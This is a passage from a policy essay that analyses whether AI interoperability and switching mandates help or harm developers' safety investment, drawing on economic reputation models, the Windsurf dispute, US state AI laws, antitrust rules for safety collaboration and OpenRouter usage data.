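The calculation assumes that customers are certain to find out after one year. If they took three years, and the developer skipped the safeguard throughout, the multiplier would fall from 4 to about 1. Faster discovery could therefore improve safety as much as a fourfold rise in departures. Supporters of switching can also argue that easier switching speeds up discovery, because customers have more reason to look when they can act on what they find.

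Easier switching also lets customers leave for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a lower price elsewhere. A developer loses less by driving away a customer who would soon have left anyway. If a fifth of customers would have left each year regardless, the multiplier would fall from 4 to about 1.8. The real drop is probably smaller, because a developer with a good reputation also gains customers who leave its rivals.

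The formula also assumes that customers have a better provider to switch to. If every developer has dropped the same safeguard, being able to switch is worth little. The formula leaves out fines, lawsuits and the developer's own wish to avoid harm, which could keep a safeguard in place even when the threat of losing customers is too weak to do so.

Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, used a similar condition but calculated prices and sales from a model of the market. In that model, customers learn after each period whether the firm delivered high quality, and if it didn't, they never trust it again. More competition lowers the profits of a trusted firm, but it also lowers what the firm could earn after losing that trust. If the second effect is larger, competition makes a good reputation more valuable. Once a firm that lost trust would earn nothing, more competition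 can only make a good reputation less valuable.

In one of Bar-Isaac's examples, the firm can commit to high quality if it has between 3 and 23 rivals, but not if it has fewer or more. In another, the firm has five rivals. As the products become more alike, it can commit to high quality at first, then can't, then can again for a while, and finally can't. Bar-Isaac picked the numbers to show that such reversals can happen, so they don't indicate where the AI market stands. But the examples are a good reason to doubt claims that competition always helps or always hurts safety.

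### Reputation when customers can walk away

Customers may trust a firm with a spotless record so completely that they blame a bad experience on bad luck. A monopolist in that position can put in less effort without losing much business, and eventually will. Hörner (2002) showed in *Reputation and Competition* how rivals can prevent this.

In Hörner's model, some firms can choose to take care and others never do. Customers can't tell them apart and see only how their own purchases turn out, which depends partly on luck. Customers pay in advance and can leave freely.

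Customers in this market will leave a supplier they still think is good if another firm looks slightly better. In the equilibrium that Hörner focuses on, they leave after a single bad outcome, and every firm that can take care always does. The retailer would drop its developer after one leaked address, even if it suspected the leak was bad luck, because other developers had no leaks. Careful firms that are unlucky therefore lose their customers too.

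Hörner points out that the basic result breaks down if customers have switching costs. However small those costs are, a firm's record eventually becomes so good that one failure is no longer enough to make customers switch. This is probably the best theoretical support for the claim that lock-in makes providers careless.

Nor does competition eliminate margins in this model. New firms pay customers to try them, rather as AI developers hand out free credits, and firms with long records charge more than their care costs. In the basic version, the premium eventually settles at

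cost of care × interest rate ÷ quality of monitoring

Monitoring quality is how well outcomes reveal care. It is 1 if careless firms always fail, and 0.5 if they succeed half as often as careful ones. A developer that values next year's money at 0.8 of this year's has an interest rate of 25%. The premium is then a quarter of the cost of care if monitoring is perfect (again 2 on a cost of 8), and half if monitoring quality is 0.5.

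The formula gives a very different answer for rare disasters. Suppose a careful developer gets through 999 years in 1,000 without one, and a careless developer gets through 990. The careless developer is ten times as likely to cause a disaster in a given year, but customers would see no difference in almost every year. The quality of monitoring is about 0.009, and the premium would have to be about 28 times the cost of care, which customers would be unlikely to pay. Hörner acknowledges more generally that competition by itself probably won't help where customers have poor information and firms have limited and costly control over quality.

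Firms can also reduce the threat of exit by cutting prices after a failure. Hörner concludes that good reputations are harder to sustain in markets where this happens. A developer that responded to a security incident with a generous discount might keep many customers who would otherwise have left.

Evidence from a laboratory experiment is less favorable. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, studied services in which the seller also tells the customer what they need, as car mechanics do. Sellers cheated significantly more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed, because falling prices hindered competition on quality. The experiment did not vary how easily customers could leave, and its participants were not AI companies. Still, buyers of AI models are in a similar position when they can't judge a provider's safety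 work.

### What campaigners propose

People who campaign for rules on AI models usually argue from innovation and fairness. Safety comes up briefly, if at all.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, makes the most detailed proposal. It borrows from net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. A developer that sells access to its model could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in price, speed or quality of service, and its own applications would count as customers. The developer could still charge more for faster service. The paper's draft statute would also ban fees for switching to another model or using several at once, and would bar developers from using confidential information from a customer's app to compete with it.

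The proposal's main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose software helps programmers write code. In May 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

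Windsurf could technically switch models, and it now offers more than 20. But some of its users left for competing products when they lost Claude, presumably because they didn't consider the other models good enough. The neutrality rule would have helped them by forcing Anthropic to keep serving Windsurf, while a ban on switching fees would not have. So the rule protects customers who want to stay at least as much as it helps those who want to leave.

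The Windsurf dispute may still bear on safety. A start-up that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason not to publicize faults in the developer's model, and a neutrality rule would make it safer for the start-up to publicize them. This argument is an inference from the dispute, not one that Ramzanali and Rajan make.

They do anticipate one safety problem, which is that a developer must be able to cut off dangerous customers. They want exceptions for unlawful activity, foreign adversaries, fraud and security risks. Read literally, though, one clause of their sample text provides that nothing in the law requires a developer to protect against malicious activity, when its purpose is surely to let developers do so. A developer that wanted to give a risky new model to a few vetted customers first would also have to show that the customers it left out were not "similarly situated".

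Some economists reply that the market needs no such rule, because a better model can displace the leader at any time. Ramzanali and Rajan answer, without offering measurements, that a series of short-lived monopolies may be worse for customers than one lasting monopoly, since small leads can compound quickly when technology moves fast.

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, make a shorter version of the case for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They compare AI models to railroads and telephone networks, which American law required to serve customers without discrimination. They worry that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the start-ups that depend on them. They don't claim that neutrality would make models safer.

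Other campaigners focus on the data users leave behind when they switch. In *Protocols and Power*, a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) expect models to become commodities and developers to lock users in through the users' accumulated data instead. They want AI applications to share stored memories with competitors through the Model Context Protocol, with the user's consent. Users could keep these memories in a hub they choose, which each assistant would read from and write to. If a developer refused, regulators could treat forcing users to use its own memory store as an illegal tie between two products.

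This brief predicts that dominant AI companies will eventually exploit their users, and it lists "weaker safety guardrails" among the possible results, alongside higher prices and less privacy. It gives no evidence that guardrails would weaken, and its examples of companies that exploited their users are search engines, shops and social networks. Moure and colleagues also concede that open standards may not be enough. Anyone can build an email service or a web browser on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate both markets.

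A portable memory hub that holds years of conversations would be an attractive target for thieves, and an assistant with access to somebody's email can do more damage than one without it. Moure and colleagues therefore want the standard to include security requirements, as in open banking, where banks share account data with other firms at the customer's request. They also want to prevent intimate conversations from being used for advertising and to let users delete what an assistant has learned about them.

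Some tools for easier switching already exist. The Data Transfer Initiative, which works on moving data between online services, describes a common format for exported chat histories on its page *AI & Data Portability*. But in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), the organization worries that AI companies will return to locking users in through their data, because doing so is profitable.

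The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, built a tool called Selective Memory to show that people can move their data without giving up their privacy. According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), the tool reads the file a user exports from ChatGPT or Claude and uses keywords and simple patterns to flag conversations about sensitive subjects such as health or money. The user decides what to keep and what to black out, then downloads the edited file for the new service. The tool runs entirely on the user's device.

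The same post makes the campaigners' most direct safety argument. Researchers now rank chatbots on matters such as child safety, but a ranking is of little use to someone who would lose years of history by switching. The post calls the freedom to leave "a safety feature". It mainly means users' own safety, and it says that moving can endanger them. People must install programming software to run the tool, and the exported file is a readable record of everything they have told the chatbot. For an activist stopped at a checkpoint, that file could be more dangerous than staying with a careless provider.

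## The case that safety rules matter more than market structure

Supporters of the third position focus on victims who aren't customers. A user can move their chat history to a safer service, but a hospital whose computers are attacked with the help of an AI model it never bought can't protect itself by switching. If a failure drives away no customers, developers can ignore it whether they are shielded from competition or competing fiercely. Supporters therefore argue that safety has to come from legal minimums, audits and courts that make developers pay for damage.

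Suppose a safeguard costs 14 a year and a regulator catches four out of five developers that skip it. With a fine of 18, skipping the safeguard loses money on average, whatever the developer's profit margin, provided the developer can pay. If legislators could count on such fines, they could judge interoperability mandates by their effects on prices and innovation, and leave safety to other laws.

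Marciniak (2026) defends part of this view in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of research on AI and human rights in the EU. Marciniak considers competition enforcement necessary but not sufficient, and also calls for impact assessments, public technical expertise and enforceable remedies. But Marciniak includes interoperability among the safeguards too, and thinks the danger to rights is greatest where, among other things, a provider is hard to replace. The review therefore supports the claim that competition is not enough, but not the stronger claim that market structure hardly matters.

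### Who pays for safety in Tsoy's model

The stronger claim needs a model in which market structure can vary while safety is measured. Tsoy's model, with one provider and several competing client firms, is suitable. The example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots may give travelers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. Such accidents cost the agencies money. They cost the provider nothing directly, but agencies will pay more for a model that causes fewer of them. The companies move in this order:

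1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices follow.

Each agency has a target level of safety and adds to the provider's safety work until it reaches that target. The target is higher than the level that would maximize the industry's profits, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from the others. With five agencies whose trips are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the model's formulas imply that an agency that gains $3.50 from having fewer accidents takes $2 of that from its four rivals, so the industry gains only $1.50. If doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents, each agency aims for about 50% more training than it would if all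 five coordinated.

This is "too much" only in terms of profit. If we also count what travelers gain from lower prices, the five agencies aim slightly too low, and even that measure leaves out the harm accidents do to travelers.

More competition can still lower safety targets. In the same example, moving from five unrelated products to five nearly identical ones lowers each agency's target by about a quarter, because each agency sells less and therefore saves less by preventing accidents. The agencies' targets still exceed the level the industry would choose, but only because that level has fallen even further.

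The provider, by contrast, trains too little, because it pays for training before it bargains over fees and then recovers only part of the benefit to the five agencies. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power, the agencies also train, and quadrupling the provider's training doubles its value to them. The provider then does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry if it charges a flat subscription, and about 18% if it charges by the token. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid for more, but each bargains alone.

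The paper's appendix on several providers is the part closest to the question of interchangeability. An agency that can threaten to switch providers gets a lower fee. The provider's training stays the same, because the threat changes how the two sides divide the gains but not the return on extra training. But switching must remain somewhat difficult. Otherwise, providers undercut one another until they earn nothing from serving clients, and leave the market until only one remains.

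If that is right, a mandate would cut prices without affecting safety until margins became dangerously thin, and would then damage safety severely and suddenly. Critics who expect safety to decline gradually as margins shrink would be wrong, though perhaps right that it would eventually suffer. But the appendix only sketches how to extend the model and doesn't fully solve the extended version. It also assumes that a provider can always pay for training that is worth its cost, which critics of mandates dispute.

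The threat of adopting an open-weight model also does not change investment. But if the agencies do adopt one, no provider does safety training on their behalf, and total safety is generally lower.

These results don't apply to catastrophes. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes and covers only lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer with more training. So neither side can cite the results when arguing about, for example, a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

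The formula for the agencies' target shows why harm to outsiders is a separate problem from competition. It multiplies a term that depends on competition by a term for the agencies' own losses from accidents. When all the harm falls on outsiders, the second term is zero, so the product is zero at any level of competition. The formula therefore expresses the third position, though it assumes that companies care only about profit.

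### What a minimum level or a liability rule changes

A safety floor can apply to the provider's model or to an agency's finished product. Suppose the agencies' target is 100 and the provider contributes 30. The units are arbitrary, but the pattern follows from the formal model.

| Rule | Provider | Agency | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Provider must reach 60 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
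| Provider must reach 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Finished product must reach 120 | 30 | 90 | 120 |

A moderate safety floor for the provider shifts work from the agencies to the provider without changing total safety. It can still raise the industry's profits, since the provider was doing too little of the work. Total safety rises only when the floor exceeds the level the agencies wanted anyway. Agencies want no safety work on harms they don't care about, so even a low floor would add some there. Tsoy also notes that weak safety rules could lower safety in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which had one provider and one client. This does not happen in Tsoy's model.

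Strict safety floors reduce profits. Agencies may then refuse to use the model, or the provider may leave the market. This makes it hard to judge competition policy on its own merits, because an interchangeability mandate reduces the same profits. A provider that makes a profit of 10 a year can afford a floor that costs it 6, but not if easier switching has already cut its fees by 5.

The conflict is milder when every provider must meet the floor. All their costs rise, so they can all raise prices, and customers can't avoid the increase by switching. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, with properly designed audits and sufficiently large fines, but no real regulator enforces rules perfectly.

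If a law only moves liability for accidents from the agencies to the provider, safety does not change in the model, because the provider passes the cost back through higher fees. Liability for harm that nobody paid for before makes preventing accidents more valuable, but it also makes the business less profitable, which leaves less profit to protect. Safety investment rises if training can prevent most of the accidents, but it can fall if most are unavoidable.

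Liability is also limited for the worst harms because, as Shavell pointed out, a company cannot pay more than it has. A safety floor applies before anyone is hurt and doesn't depend on the developer's wealth in the same way. This is probably the best reason to want both liability and a floor. Burnat and Davidson's illustrative example, in which audits accounted for most of the effect, is consistent with this.

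### The floors that exist

American states have moved faster than Congress. *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, covers the New York law alongside California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls the Illinois law the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

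| Measure | Main duties | Start | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on large ones |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
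| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audit | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, a safety team, an external auditor, a board committee | Signed September 2026 | Nobody by law; six companies have promised to |

The state laws are binding, and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but they mainly require disclosure. A developer writes and publishes its own framework, then has to account for how it follows it. Two companies can both comply even if one tests for three months and the other for three weeks. In Tsoy's terms, such a law makes the provider announce a number but doesn't set the number it must reach. The announcement is useful to customers and regulators, but the provider can still choose a low number.

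The fines are also small for companies this large. If skipping a safeguard saves $50 million, a $1 million fine won't change the decision, even if the company is certain to be caught. The threat of bad publicity or a later lawsuit may deter companies more.

The Accord is broader but less binding. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. As Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Trump called it "morally binding", and its text allows that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) lists cybersecurity and biosecurity among its subjects, so it at least addresses harm to outsiders. But it doesn't slow development. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's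 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in December each company agreed to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep all these promises by February without anyone outside it having established whether its models are safe.

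*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord. Both sell access to AI models through their clouds, so a retailer can already buy from a company outside the Accord without going abroad.

The federal government also has a voluntary, confidential process for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish the process. Until he does, rivals can't tell what the government expects of each of them, and customers can't use the results to choose a provider.

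So none of the American measures sets a substantive minimum for every competitor. The text of the EU's AI Act comes closer, since it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU, including developers based elsewhere, to assess and reduce serious risks. But the law initially lets developers judge for themselves much of what is adequate.

### Why a floor with gaps makes switching matter again

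One serious objection to relying on minimum safety rules is that law moves slowly. Illinois will get its first audits in 2028, and an annual audit may describe models that their developer has already replaced. Legislators can keep up by letting developers write their own frameworks and revise them as models change, but then the developers set the standard. If legislators require a particular test instead, developers can learn to pass it, and it may miss new dangers. A regulator with the power to update tests every few months would avoid some of these problems, but it would have a lot of discretion.

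The other objection is that safety floors miss foreign rivals. A state can fine a developer that has offices and customers there, but it has much less power over a company abroad that releases an open-weight model for anyone to download. Customers can already use such models. Ramzanali and Rajan note that the coding tool Windsurf offers models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba alongside those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

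Market structure still matters when a safety floor covers only some developers. The retailer with a $60,000 switching cost tolerates a premium of up to $2,500 a month, so it stays with a covered developer if the floor adds $1,000 a month to its bill. If a mandate cuts its switching cost to $12,000, it tolerates only $500 a month and will leave for an equally good model from a developer that the floor doesn't reach. Easier switching can therefore undermine a floor unless the floor covers every realistic alternative.

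How much use shifts to models the rules don't cover depends on how good those models are and whether buyers trust them. A bank might refuse an unaudited model however cheap it is. Legislators could also require buyers such as hospitals and government agencies to use only models that meet the minimum safety standard. That would protect those buyers and deny careless developers some revenue, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading a model that falls short of the standard.

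### Writing safety conditions into a mandate

A legislature that wants interchangeability could try to close some of these gaps in the mandate. The most obvious way is to give only providers that meet the safety floor the right to connect to a rival's systems or receive its customers' data.

Under the EU's second payment services directive, adopted in 2015, an open banking firm generally needs authorization or registration from a national regulator before it can read customers' account data or start payments for them. The bank doesn't choose who qualifies. The Digital Markets Act instead leaves the first judgment to the gatekeeper, which must open its system but may take measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" to protect that system's integrity. The gatekeeper has to justify those measures, and the Commission or a court can correct its judgment later. The Android decision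 falls somewhere between the two approaches, with independent certification for sensitive features.

Licensing by a regulator seems a better starting point for AI models than letting incumbents decide which rivals are safe, because incumbents have an obvious conflict of interest. They could still abuse a licensing system by lobbying for a standard that matches their own paperwork, or for requirements that only large companies can afford. A $5 million audit would cost a developer with $10 billion in revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but it would cost one with $50 million 10%. New York's revenue threshold spares small developers that burden, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. Basing duties on a model's capabilities would be more sensible, with public funding to help small firms pay for audits.

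Even a fair license leaves the developer in control of the connection. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a news report that Wells Fargo and PNC pushed financial technology firms to use a data company backed by banks. An AI developer might likewise insist on its own "secure" channel, then charge for it or run it slowly. An open technical standard that the developer's own products also had to use would make this harder.

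A mandate also needs exceptions that let developers refuse dangerous customers, but safety reasons can be hard to tell from commercial ones. When Anthropic cut Windsurf's access, a spokesperson cited "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", while Kaplan objected to supplying OpenAI. Both reasons may have been true. But if a mandate excused any refusal that a developer attributed to safety, developers would have an incentive to add a safety reason to their commercial ones.

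The payments directive has a useful rule that lets a bank deny a licensed firm access for objective, documented reasons connected with fraud or unauthorized access, but requires the bank to report the incident to the regulator immediately. An AI version could let a developer stop service at once in an emergency, then require it to file its evidence within a few days. It could also require the developer to show that it would treat its own applications the same way. Appeals would need to be quick, since a start-up might not survive one that took six months. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft statute would make developers publish their policies on denying service and on who gets priority, so an adjudicator could at least compare a refusal with those policies.

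A company can also refuse a rival partially, by giving it worse service. Ramzanali and Rajan mention a Federal Trade Commission finding that a large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve a big AI partner. An incumbent could similarly use safety as a pretext for extra screening that adds two seconds to every reply a rival's product receives. Regulators would have to measure the quality of service as well as access.

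Customers who switch AI services can lose their safety settings, a problem that bank customers don't have. The retailer may have required a human to approve refunds over $200 and blocked certain topics. A parent may have set limits on a teenager's chatbot account. If the data moves and the limits don't, the new service may treat the teenager as an adult. Settings that the customer chose are plausibly among the "digital assets" that the EU's Data Act lets customers transfer, but the developer's own filters are not.

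A mandate could require providers to export a customer's safety settings in a common format, and require the receiving service to keep its strictest setting on until the customer has tested the new setting. "Strict" may mean different things in two models, so the export should include examples of what the old service allowed and blocked. An incumbent could misuse the rule by designing settings that rivals cannot reproduce, then refusing to release the data by claiming that those rivals cannot preserve safety. Customers should therefore be able to override a mismatch in their own settings after a warning, though perhaps not for a child's account.

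The last condition concerns banned users. Someone who loses an account for writing malware can open another elsewhere in minutes, and easier switching makes that slightly quicker. Developers could warn one another by sharing the person's identity or the pattern of the attack. Sharing patterns is less invasive and often more useful, because attackers can easily change names. Shared blacklists could harm innocent customers, and an incumbent could abuse them by reporting a competitor's best customers as suspicious or by using the reports to learn who those customers are. A neutral body could hold the reports, require evidence and hear appeals. Each developer should then decide for itself whether to ban the person, since automatic bans everywhere would let one company's mistake exclude someone from the whole market.

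Each of the four conditions has drawbacks, and nobody has tried the full set on AI models. The admission and refusal rules have precedents in banking, but the other two are closer to guesses about what would work.

### When competitors cooperate on safety

Sharing abuse reports also requires competitors to communicate, which raises concerns under competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms.

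Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that much joint safety work would survive antitrust scrutiny but that fear of a lawsuit discourages it anyway. Such work could include testing one another's models, reporting near misses, sharing methods or pooling computing power for tests. OpenAI and Anthropic did evaluate each other's models in 2025, but only publicly released ones. Felstead suggests that antitrust worries may have kept unreleased models out, but this is conjecture, and companies also have commercial reasons not to show a rival their next product. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help, though it could also benefit from a weaker law, even if it is sincere.

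An agreement to pause is the hardest case. If three developers promise to stop building a certain kind of model once any of them finds that it can design a pathogen, they have agreed to limit what they produce, which is a classic restraint of trade. OpenAI makes a related promise in its charter, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first and start assisting it. Felstead thinks a promise only to stop competing might count as one company's own decision, but assistance would need the other's consent and so might become an unlawful agreement. The clause is so vague that it may never apply.

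Some existing law could help. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a pause. Felstead proposes that Congress add a narrow exception for pauses linked to specific dangers, with a time limit and outside review. A 2015 cybersecurity law already exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats. Congress could extend that exemption, which would suit abuse reports well, to information about dangerous model behavior.

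The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act sooner by issuing new guidelines on collaboration between competitors that cover safety research. They withdrew their previous guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal as a commissioner, is now a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on the Accord's deadlines. Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance, though this is slower.

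Minimum legal safety requirements avoid much of this trouble. If a law requires every developer to test for a given danger before release, companies don't need to make a deal with their rivals, and companies that would have refused one must comply too. Private agreements are still useful where lawmakers don't yet know what to require, but they need outside supervision, because the developer furthest behind gains the most from declaring the leader's model too dangerous to continue.

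## How AI customers switch and whether safety moves them

An interoperability mandate can reduce margins or punish careless developers only if it leads customers to switch who would otherwise have stayed. Most of the limited data on how readily customers switch comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software can reach hundreds of models with one account and one interface. OpenRouter adds a fee of about 5.5% and publishes how many tokens each model processes. A firm that uses it can change models by editing a line of code, so OpenRouter gives a rough preview of what a mandate for common interfaces would achieve.

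### Cheaper models that customers passed over

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters, accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue. Open-weight models cost far less and scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science questions.

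How much less open models cost depends on which average you take. Over the whole period, they cost 15.66% as much as closed models, which makes closed models about six times as expensive. For summer 2025, the same study gives average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of about eight. Taboga quotes both the "six times" and the dollar prices in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* without reconciling them, and Nagle and Yue don't reconcile them either. The two ratios probably reflect different ways of averaging, and either one leaves a large price gap to explain.

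Some customers seem to have passed up a model that was both better and cheaper. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the science questions (75% to 67%) and on a programming test (52% to 46%), and it cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00. GPT-4.1 still got far more use. Across all models, Nagle and Yue estimate that an open model got 63–88% less use than a closed one with the same price and scores, though the gap was not statistically significant in every version of the calculation. The estimate is a correlation, and they couldn't observe brand, reliability or safety features, any of which could explain part of the gap.

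Still, the interface can't be what held these customers back, because OpenRouter had already standardized it. The remaining obstacles are the work of retesting, distrust of unfamiliar (often Chinese) developers, habit, and differences in quality that benchmarks miss. A legislature can do little about most of these through mandates.

The sample could overstate or understate how much customers switch. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and its customers had chosen a service built for switching between models. Large firms with negotiated contracts and security reviews probably switch less. But the data also leave out firms that run open-weight models on their own computers, which may be the ones that switched most thoroughly.

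Loyalty to a developer may not fully explain why customers overpay. Nagle and Yue calculated that total spending would have risen by only 1.0–3.5% if open models had not existed and their users had bought the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. The increase is small partly because the big developers also sell cheap closed models, so some customers who overpaid could have saved money without leaving closed models.

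### What happens when the models are identical

Many companies host the same open-weight model, which makes them about as interchangeable as AI sellers can be. Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts for DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Closed models usually cost the same from every seller, but hosts of open models undercut each other, which is largely why open models are cheap.

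In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability. Critics of mandates can fairly cite this as evidence of what happens to prices when sellers become alike. But companies that host open models don't have to pay to train them, so their prices are a poor guide to what a frontier developer would charge or could survive on.

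The short-run response to price was surprisingly small. When a host's price was 1% lower, its daily tokens were about 1.1% higher. In the textbook model that Narayanan and Kapur use, the cheapest host would take all the business. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, which explains some of the gap between that model and the data, and customers may not react to a price change within a day. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host in many cases, so the figure partly reflects its algorithm rather than customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues call the figure preliminary and say they can't fully separate the effect of price from other causes. It also compares hosts of the same model, so it isn't a sound basis for predicting how many customers Anthropic would lose by raising its prices.

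### Loyal to the developer, not to the model

Customers change models quickly. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of the traffic, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year.

However, much of this movement was between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rivals' models barely changed. The same thing happened with the next Claude. But Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have attracted new work without reducing use of other models. Demirer and colleagues only compared usage in the 20 days before and after each release, so other events could have played a part. Still, the pattern is consistent with businesses finding it easier to retest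 their prompts on a model closely related to the one they know.

Using several models at once is another way to avoid lock-in. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that this was common among apps on OpenRouter. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers are probably larger and more established, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of those firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model, and Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mostly experimenting. Most of the models in use on Azure were OpenAI's, so a firm that used two may still have depended on one developer.

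### The shift of 2026

If the data stopped in 2025, the natural conclusion would be that customers are hard to move. In 2026 the traffic moved a great deal. Taboga estimated weekly use of the closed models of four American developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) on OpenRouter:

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four, trillion tokens | Share of the four |
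|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four developers' share of traffic fell from 62% to 23% in six months, even though their own traffic nearly tripled, because they got only about 17% of the growth. Most of the change came from new work going elsewhere. Some existing customers must have left as well, but we can't tell how many from these totals.

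Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* gives a figure closer to Nagle and Yue's. In a later snapshot of OpenRouter, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that could be attributed to either open or closed models, up from about a fifth in mid-2025. Tunguz is an investor, but Taboga's numbers move in the same direction.

By November, Chinese developers were well ahead in volume. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, and that six of the nine most used models were Chinese, together accounting for 111 trillion. 刘 (2026) adds in the longer Chinese version, *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, that American models were still far ahead in spending. Claude models took the largest share of spending in most kinds of task. For writing and changing code, Claude Opus 5.5 had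 22% of spending, and the top Chinese model had 10.1%.

For the argument about safety budgets, customer spending matters more than token volume. A developer can lose most of its traffic to cheap rivals and keep most of its revenue if the lost traffic is low-paying bulk work. Something like this appears to have happened on OpenRouter, though the figures cover only that platform's customers and don't include the cost of serving them.

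Individual firms can switch completely, without a mandate, when the saving is large. According to Taboga, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. By the earlier formula, Lindy's premium had grown larger than its switching cost spread over the months it planned for.

### How close the alternatives are

A customer's right to leave a provider is more valuable when there is a good alternative. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A retailer content with the best closed model of early September could therefore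 have an open-weight equivalent in December, at least by index score.

The lag has no clear trend. On the day each model's weights came out, it was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. After each release, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better model. Epoch AI, a research group that uses its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

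The measured gap also depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of closed models' recent gains don't show up on public benchmarks at all. So the three-month figure is probably too low for a business with unusual or difficult work. The retailer would have to test the models on its own refund conversations to find out.

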